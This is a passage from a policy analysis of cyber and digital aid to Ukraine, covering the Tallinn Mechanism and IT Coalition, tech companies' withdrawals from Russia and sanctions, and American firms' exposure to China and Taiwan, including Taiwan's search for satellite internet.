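In May 2023, at Estonia's initiative, Ukraine and nine other governments agreed to coordinate civilian cyber aid to Ukraine. They launched the Tallinn Mechanism that December. Ukrainska Pravda's *Donors raise €200 million over past year to ensure Ukraine's resilience* (2024) lists 11 donors a year later: Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Norway, Finland, Czechia and Spain have since joined, bringing the number to 15. The European Union, NATO and the World Bank are observers.

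EU Cyber Direct's *From National Initiatives to Regional Impact* describes how projects are approved and funded. A Ukrainian ministry or infrastructure operator enters a proposal in an online catalogue. One Ukrainian working group checks whether it is technically feasible, and a second, drawn from many government bodies, checks whether it fits national priorities. Donor governments then choose which approved projects to fund. Italy, for instance, has paid nearly €900,000 for two projects in the Ternopil region to modernise infrastructure and build a secure network, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Italy to lead Tallinn Mechanism, provide EUR 1 mln for Ukraine's cybersecurity*.

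Each donor pays through its own development agency or a contractor such as CRDF, which hosts CDAC, so Ukraine's authorities do not handle the money. This probably reassures donors. In November 2023, a month before the launch, Ukraine dismissed two of its top cyber officials, whom anti-corruption investigators accused of embezzling $1.7 million through software purchases.

The procedure prevents much of the duplication of 2022, but it is slow. By early 2025 Ukraine had approved many projects and donors were ready to pay for them, yet little was being built. That May, Ukraine's digital ministry set up a project office to connect donors, contractors and recipients. Estonia's aid agency, ESTDEV, paid for the office at first, and Britain and Italy were due to take over in 2026. In its first year, the office helped complete seven projects worth nearly €6 million for recipients that included the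 Chornobyl nuclear plant and the border guard. About 70 more were waiting for a donor's decision in May 2026.

The speed of cyber aid still seems to be a problem. At the Tallinn Mechanism members' meeting in Rome in autumn 2026, Ukraine proposed a new mechanism for rapid cyber aid, as its National Security and Defence Council announced in *Україна запропонувала новий механізм оперативної кібердопомоги на зустрічі Талліннського механізму в Римі*.

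The Tallinn Mechanism's published funding totals do not quite add up. Its members had raised more than €200 million by December 2024, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2024). In October 2025 they announced another €60.9 million for that year and said it brought the total to €241.7 million (Government of the Netherlands, 2025). Subtracting the new money leaves about €181 million, less than they had reported ten months earlier. The next total, in the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting* (2026), was €302.6 million, which is exactly €241.7 million plus €60.9 million. The October total therefore probably left out the €60.9 million, although the members may have counted it twice.

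If the first explanation is right, new commitments have fallen steeply. They came to about €240 million by the end of 2024 and €61 million in 2025. *Кіберкоаліція* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian government's newspaper, Урядовий кур’єр, reports just over €32 million in 2026 by early November. The €240 million may include programmes that donors had already begun. Even so, the "continued growth" that the members claimed in March 2026 is true only of the running total.

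Ukraine's need for help with cyber defence has not fallen. Its computer emergency team handled almost 6,000 cyberattacks in 2025, 37% more than the year before, according to Delo.ua's *Талліннський механізм*. A deputy digital minister said, in remarks released by the ministry, that Russia had struck Ukrainian data centres more than 30 times in two months.

Companies have a different role here than they did in 2022. Early in 2026 the members opened a website where firms can look for tenders and partners, and more than 150 companies from 19 countries registered in the first three months. A firm that wins one of these contracts gets paid, but Ukraine and a donor have already decided whom it will defend. The contracts solve the problem of payment for some companies but do not replace the largest gifts. Microsoft alone values its support since 2022 at more than $700 million, roughly twice what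 all the members together have committed.

### The IT Coalition

The IT Coalition does similar work for Ukraine's armed forces. Estonia and Luxembourg lead it. They founded it with Ukraine, Belgium, Denmark, Latvia and Lithuania on 19 September 2023, at a meeting of the group of countries that supply Ukraine with weapons. In 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence listed the other members as Britain, Canada, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

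A member can send help directly or pay into a common fund, which NATO's procurement agency spends on the members' behalf. In the first year, members kept control of most of their money. The Estonian Ministry of Defence reported €410 million from individual states and €72 million for joint purchases. It also reported that joint efforts delivered €102.7 million of equipment and services.

The coalition had raised €1.1 billion by May 2025 and €1.85 billion by its third anniversary in September 2026. Most of this money is for communications rather than cyber defence in the narrow sense. Цензор.НЕТ's *Україна та 17 партнерів*, citing the Ukrainian defence ministry, reports €728 million for radios that help units communicate and control drones, and €445 million for satellite communications. The ministry wants the satellite money to reduce dependence on a single supplier, and the events of October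 2026 showed why. The rest pays for things such as data centres, cloud services, security training and the DELTA battlefield system.

The United States belongs to the Tallinn Mechanism but is only an observer in the IT Coalition, like France, the European Union and NATO. Schroeder reports that Washington has declined a more active role and given no official reason. It may have left military technology to the Europeans, as it seems to have done with digital aid generally. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said explicitly in February 2025 that Europe should provide the overwhelming share of military aid, and he pushed for its coalitions to expand.

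The United States is an observer in the IT Coalition but has still contributed to it. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *To support Ukraine, the IT Coalition has mobilized €1.1 billion*, Estonia's deputy defence minister lists the United States, Germany and Sweden as having made particularly significant contributions. The coalition lacks Washington's help in dealing with companies. People who know its work told Schroeder that a more active American role would be a clear benefit, because most of the firms the coalition wants to work with have their headquarters in the United States.

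### The cuts of 2025

The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025. The agency had managed about a third of the early American money for Ukraine and had run the infrastructure programme, so its closure removed the main civilian body through which the US government could have paid for cyber defence. The damage is hard to measure, partly because the government had never published a clear account of its digital aid.

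The United States may have withdrawn money from the Tallinn Mechanism, though the evidence is indirect. It was still listed as a member in autumn 2026, but it is not among the countries that EU Cyber Direct lists as having paid for the project office's completed and current projects. New commitments also fell sharply in the year of the cuts. However, the members' joint statements do not give each country's share, and the United States may have paid for work outside the project office.

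The cuts also came when companies were least able to make up for them. Axon and colleagues had warned that outrage at the invasion would fade and firms would find it harder to justify the expense to their own managers. They also said nobody properly understood what would happen if companies withdrew their licences, cloud services and remote analysts.

### Who decided

The party that decided which states got a service varied from case to case. A party can pay for a service without deciding who gets it, so the table lists the one that could have refused and enforced that refusal.

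| Case | Who decided | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Amazon move state data abroad | The companies and Ukraine | Ukraine changed its law and released the data. The companies chose to do the work free. |
| Google opens Project Shield to some governments | Google | Governments could apply, under a rule Google wrote. |
| SpaceX refuses coverage near Sevastopol | Musk | Ukraine asked and had no means of appeal. |
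| SpaceX blocks unlisted Starlink terminals | SpaceX and Ukraine | Ukraine keeps the list, and American sanctions already banned Russian use. |
| SpaceX's Starshield slows down in October 2026 | Disputed | Officials blame Musk, and Musk says such limits are the government's decision. |
| CDAC's members donate licences | Each company | Ukrainian bodies asked. Allied governments had little say. |
| Cisco supplies switches for the power grid | Cisco, with American help | An official arranged transport for the first shipment. |
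| Tallinn Mechanism projects | Governments | Ukraine proposes and a donor chooses. Companies decide only whether to bid. |
| IT Coalition purchases | Governments | Ukraine sets priorities, and members or NATO's agency buy. |

Musk's refusal over Sevastopol and Google's rule were unilateral. Microsoft and Amazon acted only partly unilaterally, because they needed Ukraine's consent but apparently not Washington's. Companies had the most freedom when they could provide a service from abroad at their own expense, as they did with much of the help in 2022. Once they needed a government's data, transport or money, they had to share the decision.

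## Companies that withdrew from Russia, and those that stayed

A company can stop serving a country on its own, though it needs a government's cooperation to rescue that government's data. On 2 March 2022 Fedorov appealed on Twitter to Oracle and SAP, two large makers of business software. About three hours later Oracle tweeted that it "has already suspended all operations in the Russian Federation". It did not respond when Reuters asked for details (Dave and Dang, 2022, *Oracle suspends operations in Russia, SAP pauses sales*). Because Oracle wrote "already", it is unclear whether Fedorov's appeal had any effect.

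Companies that said they were leaving Russia did very different things. A software company can stop selling to new customers, stop helping existing ones, stop sending them security updates, or disable the products they are using. Ending new sales hardly affects people who already have the software. Without security updates, their computers keep working but become easier to attack as hackers find vulnerabilities that nobody fixes. Disabling a product affects its users immediately.

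### From new sales to disabled products

Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia on 4 March 2022. That June it cut back its operations there, affecting more than 400 employees, but said it would "continue to fulfill our existing contractual obligations", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

ESET also stopped new sales but kept its existing customers. Interfax-Ukraine's *ESET stops selling new solution licenses in Russia, Belarus* (2022) reported on 9 March that these customers could still renew licences, add computers and get technical help around the clock. ESET had not sold to Russian government bodies since 2016, so it was still protecting private businesses in Russia while passing threat intelligence to Ukraine's authorities.

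Makers of network equipment ended support as well as sales. Cisco decided on 3 March to stop all business operations in Russia, "including sales and services", according to its statement *The War in Ukraine* (2022). On 23 June it began to wind down the business and offered refunds for prepaid services where the law allowed. Fortinet, which makes firewalls, ended sales, support and professional services, according to SC Magazine. Juniper Networks announced in *Crisis in Ukraine* that it had suspended sales, deliveries and support. Oracle went further and refused to let affected customers subscribe again from another country or get help through a third party, according to its *Update for Russian and Belarusian companies, subsidiaries, and partners*.

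SAP took much longer to end support in Russia than to stop sales. It stopped sales on 2 March 2022 and announced an "orderly exit" on 19 April (SAP, 2022). That October it expected to end its Russian service business by the end of the year. But Reuters' *SAP plans to discontinue support for Russian & Belarusian customers* (2023) reported that maintenance contracts there would run until the end of 2023, almost 22 months after sales stopped. SAP had said in 2022 that it was working out how to end support while honouring its legal obligations to customers who were not under sanctions.

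Cisco did not mention security updates separately from services in its announcement. Customers often get updates for network equipment through a support contract, so they may have lost both together. Norton, the antivirus maker, was much more explicit in a March 2022 notice, which appears in the thread *Sanctions?* on its customer forum. The company told Russian and Belarusian customers that the installed program would keep running but would receive no new updates or virus definitions, which it needs to recognise new malware. Norton also would not help customers whose computers were infected, or let anyone reinstall a broken copy, because it counted reinstallation as an update.

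Atlassian, which makes project management software, paused all new sales in Russia but suspended existing licences only for state-owned bodies and organisations that supported the invasion (Atlassian, 2022). A staff member said that customers running the software on their own servers would lose renewals, support and updates.

SAP could not switch off software that customers had installed on their own machines, and its finance chief, Luka Mucic, said that ending support was the most it could do (InformationWeek, *SAP Exits Russia, Shuts Down Cloud*). It could shut down its cloud services, and on 24 March 2022 it announced that it would do so in Russia. A day earlier, it had written to customers offering to move their data abroad so that they could keep using the service. Myroniuk (2022) reported the letter in *Germany's software giant SAP keeps its Russian clients* and called the company's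 promises apparently hypocritical. SAP later confirmed that companies not under sanctions could have their data deleted, returned or moved. In May it told Fortune (2022) that it would not renew Russian customers' cloud contracts, so those who moved kept the service until their subscriptions ran out.

The Czech antivirus company Avast stopped selling its products in Russia in March 2022 and later disabled those that people already had. CTK's *Avast suspends sales operations in Russia over Ukraine* (2022) reported the sales halt and Avast's statement that its business had been generating $2.5 million a year in sales tax for the Russian government. Russians who later opened its antivirus programs saw a message that the service was "not supported in your country or region", according to Mind's *Czech Avast stops selling its antivirus and CCleaner software in Russia*. Avast also blocked CCleaner,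 its computer-cleaning program, although users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN).

The CCleaner block probably began around the start of 2024. When Tagunok complained on the program's forum, in *This product (CCleaner for Mac) is not supported in your current location*, someone replied that the cause was EU sanctions that had "just been renewed", and linked to the announcement of 29 January 2024. Avast therefore seems to have disabled its products almost two years after withdrawing them from sale.

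The cases of SAP and Avast show how much a supplier's power over a customer depends on how its product works. Cloud services protected Ukraine's registers from missiles, but they also let the provider cut a customer off. A customer that keeps software on its own servers is harder for the supplier to cut off but has to look after those servers itself.

### What the law required

Companies gave sanctions as a reason for some of these steps, but often did more than sanctions required. Microsoft said it was stopping "many aspects" of its Russian business to comply with government decisions, and separately announced that it was suspending all new sales. Cloudflare cut off customers it had linked to sanctioned banks, Russian influence campaigns and the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk. It also ended paid access in those two regions, which were under comprehensive sanctions, but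 kept serving its other customers in Russia.

Some companies believed the law prohibited security updates. Norton cited export controls. Veritas, a data management company, told its partners in *Russia/Belarus– sanctions update 10 March 2022* (2022) that American and EU sanctions barred it from supplying upgrades, updates or support, even to existing customers. Yet Microsoft, also an American company, continued to update software for Russian schools and hospitals, and ESET, based in the EU, continued to serve its customers. The rules may have applied differently to these companies' products, or their lawyers may have interpreted the rules differently. A company with few Russian customers had little reason to risk a penalty by choosing a more lenient interpretation.

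The US government later made an explicit exception for internet communications. On 7 April 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued General License 25, according to Kelley Drye's *U.S. Issues Telecommunications & Internet Communications General License for Russia*. A general licence lets anyone do what it describes without applying for permission. OFAC's *General License No. 25* authorised telecommunications with Russia and, with some exceptions, the supply of services, software, hardware and technology for communicating over the internet, such as instant messaging.

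This exception came about a month after most of the withdrawals and did not remove every legal obstacle. It lifted prohibitions in the Treasury's sanctions, but Norton had cited export controls, which the Commerce Department administers. The exception also permitted companies to provide services without requiring them to do so. An American messaging company that left Russia after April 2022 could not easily say that the Treasury had forced it to leave.

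In 2024 the United States made some of the voluntary withdrawals compulsory. On 12 June OFAC banned IT consultancy and design services for anyone in Russia, as well as support and cloud services for business management software and for design and manufacturing software. The ban took effect on 12 September, and the Commerce Department began to require export licences for the same software, according to Miller & Chevalier, a law firm. The National Law Review noted an exemption for services to organisations that Americans own or control.

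OFAC said the Treasury imposed the ban to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems. According to Mondaq's summary of the guidance, OFAC added that it did not aim to prohibit all software services to Russia, and pointed to a renewed version of the internet exception. On the same day, OFAC reissued a separate licence for transactions involving medicine and medical devices, which also mentions software updates. OFAC's *General License No. 25G* is an even later version of the internet exception, so the Treasury has kept the exception well beyond the first months of the war.

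American policy by 2024 was therefore closer to Atlassian's approach than to Norton's. The United States targeted software that helps run factories and large organisations, and tried to preserve communications and medical care. Antivirus programs do not clearly fall under either of the two types of software in the ban.

### The case for staying

Ukraine made its most sweeping request to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's naming system. On 28 February 2022, Fedorov asked it to revoke Russia's national domains, such as .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Russia, which help computers look up addresses. He also asked it to have Russian websites' security certificates revoked, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine. Marby (2022), ICANN's chief executive, replied on 2 March.

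Göran Marby refused Ukraine's request partly because, he wrote, ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority", as quoted in Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*. According to ICANN's *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, its work on national domains mostly consists of checking requests from within the country concerned. Marby also objected on principle, writing that ICANN did not restrict access to parts of the internet "regardless of the provocations". He warned that acting alone against Russia's domains would have "devastating and permanent effects", according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*.

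Companies could use only part of this argument. ICANN needs every country to accept its records, and would lose that acceptance if it punished a country. Cloudflare can drop a customer without breaking the internet's address system, so it needed other reasons to stay.

In early March, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained in *Steps we've taken around Cloudflare's services in Ukraine, Belarus, and Russia* why the company was staying in Russia. He wrote that after consulting government and civil society experts, the company had concluded that "Russia needs more Internet access, not less." He argued that leaving would do little harm to the Russian government but would limit Russians' access to foreign news and expose government critics who relied on Cloudflare for protection. He believed the government, which had repeatedly threatened to block Cloudflare, would celebrate if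 the company shut down its services there.

About a month later Prince published traffic data to support this in *What Cloudflare is doing to keep the Open Internet flowing into Russia*. He reported that Cloudflare's free privacy app was the most downloaded app in Russia's Apple store in March, and that Russian requests for a well-known American newspaper had risen fivefold. He also quoted the State Department, which considered it "critical to maintain the flow of information to the people of Russia". By its own account, Cloudflare had little money at stake, since it had minimal sales and no office in Russia and had taken steps to avoid paying taxes there.

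The data show that many Russians wanted foreign news and private connections, but that demand does not justify protecting every Russian website. Ukrainian security executives were angry about this protection. Andrii Bezverkhyi, head of the security firm SOC Prime, said that Russia should not get DDoS protection "in any way, shape or form". TechCentral reported that the sites using Cloudflare included Pravda.ru, a pro-Kremlin news site that had published an editorial questioning the legitimacy of Ukraine's borders. Cloudflare could in principle have kept its app running in Russia and stopped protecting Pravda.ru. Prince considered only whether to leave Russia entirely, which made staying easier to defend.

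Other companies kept Russians connected without protecting Russian websites. Proton waived its VPN fees for Russian customers, citing a "strong moral obligation", and the Canadian company Windscribe gave people on both sides extra free data, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Disrupters and Defenders* (2022). Demand for VPNs in Russia peaked on 14 March at 2,692% above average.

Cogent and Lumen, two companies that carry internet traffic between countries, chose to leave Russia. Russia's main operators had to find other routes, including through the state-owned Rostelecom. Russians stayed online, but the Tony Blair Institute found that the extra congestion affected internet operations in countries that had not invaded Ukraine, as far away as Tajikistan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

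### Withholding security updates

Microsoft said it kept updating Russian computers because cutting off schools and hospitals "could put at risk the health and safety of innocent civilians", in a statement the Tony Blair Institute quoted. If a hospital's computers stop receiving updates, even criminals with no interest in the war can use a publicly known flaw to lock its patient records. Microsoft's policy came close to Smith's 2017 promise of patches for every user, but it excluded customers under sanctions.

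Withholding an update can also leave people worse off than if the company had never found the flaw. Once the company releases a fix elsewhere, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what changed, then attack anyone who still has the old version.

People outside Russia also have an interest in Russian computers being secure. Attackers often take over poorly protected machines and use them to attack targets in other countries, and malware can spread across borders, as NotPetya did. Prince reported that the attack traffic Cloudflare blocked inside Russia grew massively in mid-March 2022, and said that blocking it there kept it from reaching anyone abroad. He warned that the location of a machine does not reveal who controls it. The increase illustrates the danger, but it came too soon after the withdrawals for missing updates to be a likely cause, so it does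 not show that the withdrawals made the danger worse.

The argument for withholding updates is that they also protect the Russian state. A patch fixes the same vulnerability in a hospital's network and an arms factory's network, and saves both from having to find another solution. Campaigners for a boycott added that Russia used Western filtering products to censor the internet, so updating them would help the censors.

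Atlassian cut off state bodies and left other customers alone. This is reasonable for project management software but would work badly for an operating system, because the state runs many of Russia's schools and hospitals. An operating system vendor would have to distinguish ministries from clinics rather than public from private owners. Atlassian also wanted to exclude organisations that supported the invasion indirectly. One developer who sold add-ons for its products objected that such organisations would be hard to identify, and Atlassian said it could not provide a list.

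Withholding security updates for ordinary software is likely to hurt civilians more than the state, which makes it much harder to justify than refusing new sales. A determined government can probably get many of the updates by other means. The Russian customer who complained on Norton's forum had found that the antivirus still updated fully through a VPN. A ministry's technicians can do the same or download patches in another country, while a pensioner with an old laptop may not know that updates are missing. Equipment that checks its licence with the maker is harder to update in these ways.

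### What changed inside Russia

Cisco's departure was potentially serious because, by an estimate in Silicon UK's *Cisco To Wind Down Russian, Belarus Business*, a fifth of Russia's network infrastructure relied on its equipment. But Cisco products continued to arrive. Shipping data that MarketWatch examined showed most of them coming from China, with others from countries including Vietnam, Switzerland, Mexico and the United States, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Cisco replied that its former Russian partners could no longer buy through authorised channels. Buyers who use other channels can still get a router but cannot expect Cisco to repair it or help with problems, so the loss of support may have mattered more than the end of sales.

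Some customers looked for replacements immediately. The Norton customer threatened to switch to another company if the updates did not return within a week. The Russian government had already been encouraging such changes. ESET said its government sales ended in 2016 because Russian tax rules, laws and certification procedures favoured local suppliers. After the invasion, officials told government agencies to use Russian servers to look up internet addresses and to move public websites to Russian hosts.

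Russia also began to replace foreign security certificates after several American issuers stopped supplying them to Russian sites. In early March 2022, the government encouraged citizens to install a certificate from a new state authority. A browser that trusts this authority will accept any website the authority vouches for, including a fake one that intercepts messages. Prince quoted a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the change "enables spying on Russians, now and in the future". The issuers had meant to put pressure on Russia, but they gave its government a reason to ask citizens to install a certificate that could expose their private communications.

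## Ties to China and a possible war over Taiwan

Leaving Russia cost most American technology companies little. Apple, Google and Microsoft each earned less than 1% of their revenue there. A war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory, would be much harder for some of them. Apple and Tesla earn about a fifth of their revenue in China, and nearly all of Apple's devices are assembled there.

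Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) measured these ties, one in 2024 covering China and one in 2025 covering Taiwan. If business interest guided companies in Ukraine as much as Schroeder's interviews suggest, it should also affect what they do for Taiwan.

### The 18 companies that helped Ukraine

In *Which Ties Will Bind?*, Bresnick, Luong and Curlee (2024) identified 18 American companies that had helped Ukraine on the battlefield or kept its government and infrastructure running. They left out companies that sent only humanitarian aid. For each of the 18, they looked at sales, staff, suppliers, research centres, data centres and investments in Russia and China. Much of the investment data came from fDi Markets, a Financial Times database of newly announced foreign "greenfield" projects, which are new facilities, expansions and joint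 ventures rather than purchases of existing companies.

Eleven of the 18 companies had no operations in Russia before the invasion, and the other seven had little there. Over two decades, Microsoft had announced four projects in Russia, worth $83 million in total, and Apple three, worth $12 million. None of the 2,226 sites that make Amazon's own-brand goods was in Russia.

The companies' ties to China varied much more:

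- Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Tesla had extensive ties.
- Cisco, Cloudflare, Google and Oracle had notable but weaker ones.
- Capella Space, Clearview AI, Fortem Technologies, Mandiant, Maxar, Palantir, Planet Labs, Primer, Recorded Future and SpaceX had few or none.

CSET's one-page summary, *Key Takeaways for “Which Ties Will Bind?”*, describes the ties of the first eight as "extensive (albeit varied)". This obscures how much they differ, since Google had announced $137 million of investment in China and Tesla $6.8 billion. There is better support for the summary's narrower claim that at least four companies (Tesla, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon) are far more vulnerable to Chinese pressure than they were to Russian pressure.

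Apple and Tesla are the most exposed because they depend on China for both manufacturing and sales. Tesla's Shanghai factory built 711,000 cars in 2022, 52% of the company's total. About 80% of Apple's suppliers had facilities in China, and more than 95% of its iPhones, iPads, Macs and AirPods were assembled there. Amazon depends less on China, with 32% of its own-brand manufacturing sites there.

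Microsoft has less money at stake. It earned only 1.8% of its revenue in China in 2019, but it had more than 9,000 full-time employees there in 2022, most of them in research and development. Researchers at its Asian laboratory in China wrote or co-wrote 9.3% of Microsoft's AI conference papers. China could bar local scientists from working with the company or put pressure on its staff. That would slow Microsoft's research but would not stop it from selling software.

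In *‘Big Tech in Taiwan’ with Sam Bresnick* (Sherman, Bresnick and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Bresnick called supply chains the "number one pain point". He argued that a company can rebuild a laboratory fairly quickly, but not a network of suppliers spread across several countries.

China has punished foreign businesses for much less than helping an enemy in wartime. It restricted the Chinese operations of Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate, during a dispute over an American missile defence system in South Korea. In 2019 it suspended broadcasts of NBA games after a team executive supported protesters in Hong Kong. A company that protected Taiwan's ministries from Chinese hackers could expect harsher punishment.

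### Ties to Taiwan

Bresnick (2025), in *Big Tech in Taiwan*, used much the same method to measure the companies' presence on the island. He counted 17 companies because Google had bought Mandiant. Eight had few or no ties to Taiwan, and four had much stronger ties than the rest. The table compares their investment in Taiwan with the earlier study's figures for China, which include Hong Kong and Macau.

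| Company | Investment in Taiwan, 2003–2024 | Projects in Taiwan | Suppliers in Taiwan | Jobs advertised in Taiwan, June 2025 | Investment in China, 2003 to mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $1.39 billion | 12, including 6 for research | Unknown | 195 | $137 million |
| Apple | $394 million | 3, including 2 for research | 48 of 187 | 29 | $1.17 billion |
| Microsoft | $281 million | 15, including 9 for research | Unknown | 11 | $2.1 billion |
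| Amazon | $261 million | 3, including 2 for research | 41 of 2,296 | 68 | $1.4 billion |

Only Google seems to have a larger presence in Taiwan than in China. It has run a data centre in Changhua County since 2013 and employs thousands of people on the island. One of its vice presidents called Taiwan the company's largest base for hardware research outside the United States.

The investment figures are rough. Google's total includes about $380 million for two data centres that do not appear to be operating, so the true figure is probably closer to $1 billion. Amazon's total leaves out the data centre it opened in Taiwan in June 2025. The company had announced the year before that it would invest billions of dollars in cloud infrastructure there. If it spends that much, it will have invested more in Taiwan than the database recorded for its investment in China, but it would still depend far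 more on Chinese suppliers than on Taiwanese ones.

Staff and servers in Taiwan give a company a reason to help defend the island's networks. Cisco, Microsoft and Google are already helping Taiwan improve its cyber defences, and in 2024 Cisco announced a cybersecurity centre there. But a war would also put employees on the island in danger, which might persuade a company to keep quiet until it had moved them out.

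Some of the business between American and Taiwanese companies takes place in China. Foxconn, Pegatron and Wistron are Taiwanese companies whose Chinese factories make much of what Apple sells. China could punish both Apple and a Taiwanese company by closing one of those factories.

### What the figures cannot predict

Neither study forecasts what the companies would do. Bresnick and his colleagues consider such a forecast impossible because reputation, public opinion and a company's values would also matter.

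The choice of companies also limits the conclusions the sample can support. All 18 helped Ukraine, and none had much to lose in Russia. They might have hesitated if they had owned large factories there, but the sample contains no such company. A proper test would also include firms that ignored Ukraine's appeals and compare their business in Russia with that of the firms that helped. Without that comparison, the figures measure what a company could lose in China but not how much that risk would influence its decisions.

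Cloudflare's case shows how hard it is to infer motives from this kind of data. Of the seven companies with business in Russia, only Cloudflare did not cut it back. The company said it had little at stake there, but the database lists $129 million of Cloudflare investment in Russia, more than for Microsoft, Apple or Google, which might suggest that it stayed to protect that investment.

The numbers are also going out of date. Apple's share of revenue from China, Hong Kong and Taiwan fell from 19% in 2022 to about 17% in its 2024 financial year. India now makes a considerable share of iPhones, though Bresnick expects many of the parts to come from China for the foreseeable future. Tesla, by contrast, has become more dependent on Shanghai in absolute terms. It built about 852,000 vehicles there in 2025, according to Casper's *Taiwan Opens Door to Foreign Satellite Providers* (2026).

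The companies' choices would depend largely on the kind of crisis, which neither study specifies. After an invasion, the United States and its allies would probably impose sanctions that determined many of those choices. A blockade or a long campaign of cyberattacks might be harder for companies, because business with China could still be legal while Taiwan's ministries were asking for help. Companies would then have more freedom to decide whether to help, but they would risk losing their Chinese business if they did.

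### Why companies might help anyway

More than half of the 18 companies have little to lose in China. Bresnick said in the interview that this is partly deliberate for the defence technology firms, because they want to be free to act in a war over Taiwan. They could supply satellite images, targeting software and threat intelligence without putting factories in China at risk.

The count of ten makes Taiwan's position look better than it is. Mandiant belongs to Google, which still has some business in China. SpaceX has no visible presence there, but its chief executive also runs Tesla, which does. The remaining eight do not offer everything Ukraine needed. Amazon and Microsoft moved Ukrainian government data abroad and Google absorbed DDoS attacks on public websites, but all three have business in China to protect.

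China would also suffer if the companies left. Apple's suppliers reportedly employ three million people in the country, and Tesla employs more than 20,000 at its Shanghai factory. Chinese researchers would lose contact with foreign scientists, and other investors might become wary. This gives China a reason to tolerate modest help to Taiwan, such as threat intelligence, rather than drive out a large employer.

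*In a Taiwan conflict, tough choices could come for Big Tech*, by Bresnick and Probasco, argues that these connections may even discourage escalation, because cutting them beforehand would make war less costly. The argument is most convincing in peacetime. A Chinese government that had decided to invade would already have accepted enormous economic losses, and the prospect of losing jobs at Apple's suppliers might not stop it from retaliating against Apple.

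The United States has influence over the companies too, since they depend more on the American market than on the Chinese one. Many also need advanced chips made in Taiwan, a dependence neither study measured. Losing those chips could hurt them more than losing a data centre on the island, so they have a strong interest in Taiwan's survival. But they want just as much to avoid a war, so they might not want to provoke China by helping Taiwan prepare for one.

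Bresnick and Probasco want the American government to be able to hire companies quickly in a crisis instead of relying on their charity. They also recommend finding alternatives to suppliers with deep ties to China, including Musk's companies. Contracts would settle who pays, but they would not guarantee access, as Ukraine found with Starshield.

### Google and Microsoft in peacetime

Companies are already making choices that will affect how freely they can act in a crisis. Google's search engine has been largely unavailable in China since 2010. The company later worked on a version for the Chinese market, which drew heavy criticism, and then abandoned it. It also stopped doing AI research in China.

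Microsoft chose to stay in China's search market and heavily censored Bing to satisfy the Chinese government. Bing's share of searches in China rose from 2% in late 2018 to 13% in late 2023. Microsoft has reduced some of its exposure to China, including by planning to move some researchers to Canada. Its leaders have reportedly debated whether to continue AI research in China.

Because Google withdrew from China, it has less to fear from Beijing than Microsoft does if Taiwan asks both for help, though it did not withdraw for that reason. It still has some Chinese business, including advertising sold to Chinese companies that want customers abroad.

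### Taiwan's search for satellites

Taiwan relies heavily on undersea cables to reach the rest of the internet. Several have been damaged in recent years, some reportedly by ships linked to China. If China cut the cables, satellites could keep the government and army connected, as Starlink did in Ukraine.

Starlink looked like the strongest candidate, but its talks with Taiwan collapsed in 2021. SpaceX insisted on owning all of its Taiwanese business, while Taiwan capped foreign ownership of telecoms companies at 49% directly and 60% including indirect stakes. Taiwanese officials also feared that Musk might restrict the service in a crisis to protect Tesla. More recently, Casper reports, a Chinese military commentator told the state-run *Global Times* that letting Taiwan use Starlink for military purposes "could impact" Musk's "core business in China".

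Musk's companies have also been reducing their dependence on Taiwan. Bresnick said Tesla and SpaceX were asking suppliers to move production off the island. This is a sensible precaution for a manufacturer, but it gives Musk less reason to care what happens to Taiwan.

Taiwan turned instead to OneWeb, a satellite network owned by the European company Eutelsat. Chunghwa Telecom obtained a commercial licence for the service in 2025, according to UDN's *Amazon LEO明年商轉 遠傳持28GHz頻段合作利多*. Taiwan also wanted its own network. Intelligence Online's *Taiwan pits US against European firms to build its Beyond 5G constellation* (2025) described two groups competing to build it, one with an American partner and the other with a European one. Amazon was the favourite to be the American partner.

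On 21 July 2026 Taiwan's legislature relaxed the ownership rules, which could let Starlink in (Focus Taiwan, *Bill seen easing way for Starlink's entry passes Legislative Yuan*, 2026). Regulators can now waive the limits for a satellite company that poses no threat to national security and would strengthen the telecoms sector or increase competition. Chunghwa was already seeking an exclusive partnership with Starlink, according to Jing's *Starlink's Taiwan entry gains momentum as Chunghwa Telecom seeks exclusive partnership* (2026).

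SpaceX has shown little interest so far. Starlink had said Taiwan was not a high priority, according to *Taiwan opens door to Starlink* (Chung, 2026). Taiwan's digital minister gave a commercial explanation: mobile networks already reach more than 99% of the population. After the law changed, he complained to legislators that Starlink was rather unfriendly towards Taiwan and slow to answer emails. An official from the telecoms regulator added that Starlink had not contacted the agency, according to NOWnews' *星鏈條款已過卻盼不到來台 數發部部長嘆不友善、email也不回*. The small market for home internet may be enough to explain SpaceX's lack of interest, but that lack of interest would also be consistent with Musk wanting to avoid trouble with China.

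Taiwan has made more progress with Amazon Leo, the satellite service formerly called Project Kuiper. The Taiwanese operator FarEasTone signed an agreement to resell it, according to UDN's *遠傳低軌衛星網路服務跨步 與亞馬遜Amazon Leo簽署合作協議*. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan taps Amazon Leo for next-generation government satellite network* that the government picked the service for that network in September 2026. Taiwan is also developing six satellites of its own, but they will not be ready in time to meet the government's needs in 2027.

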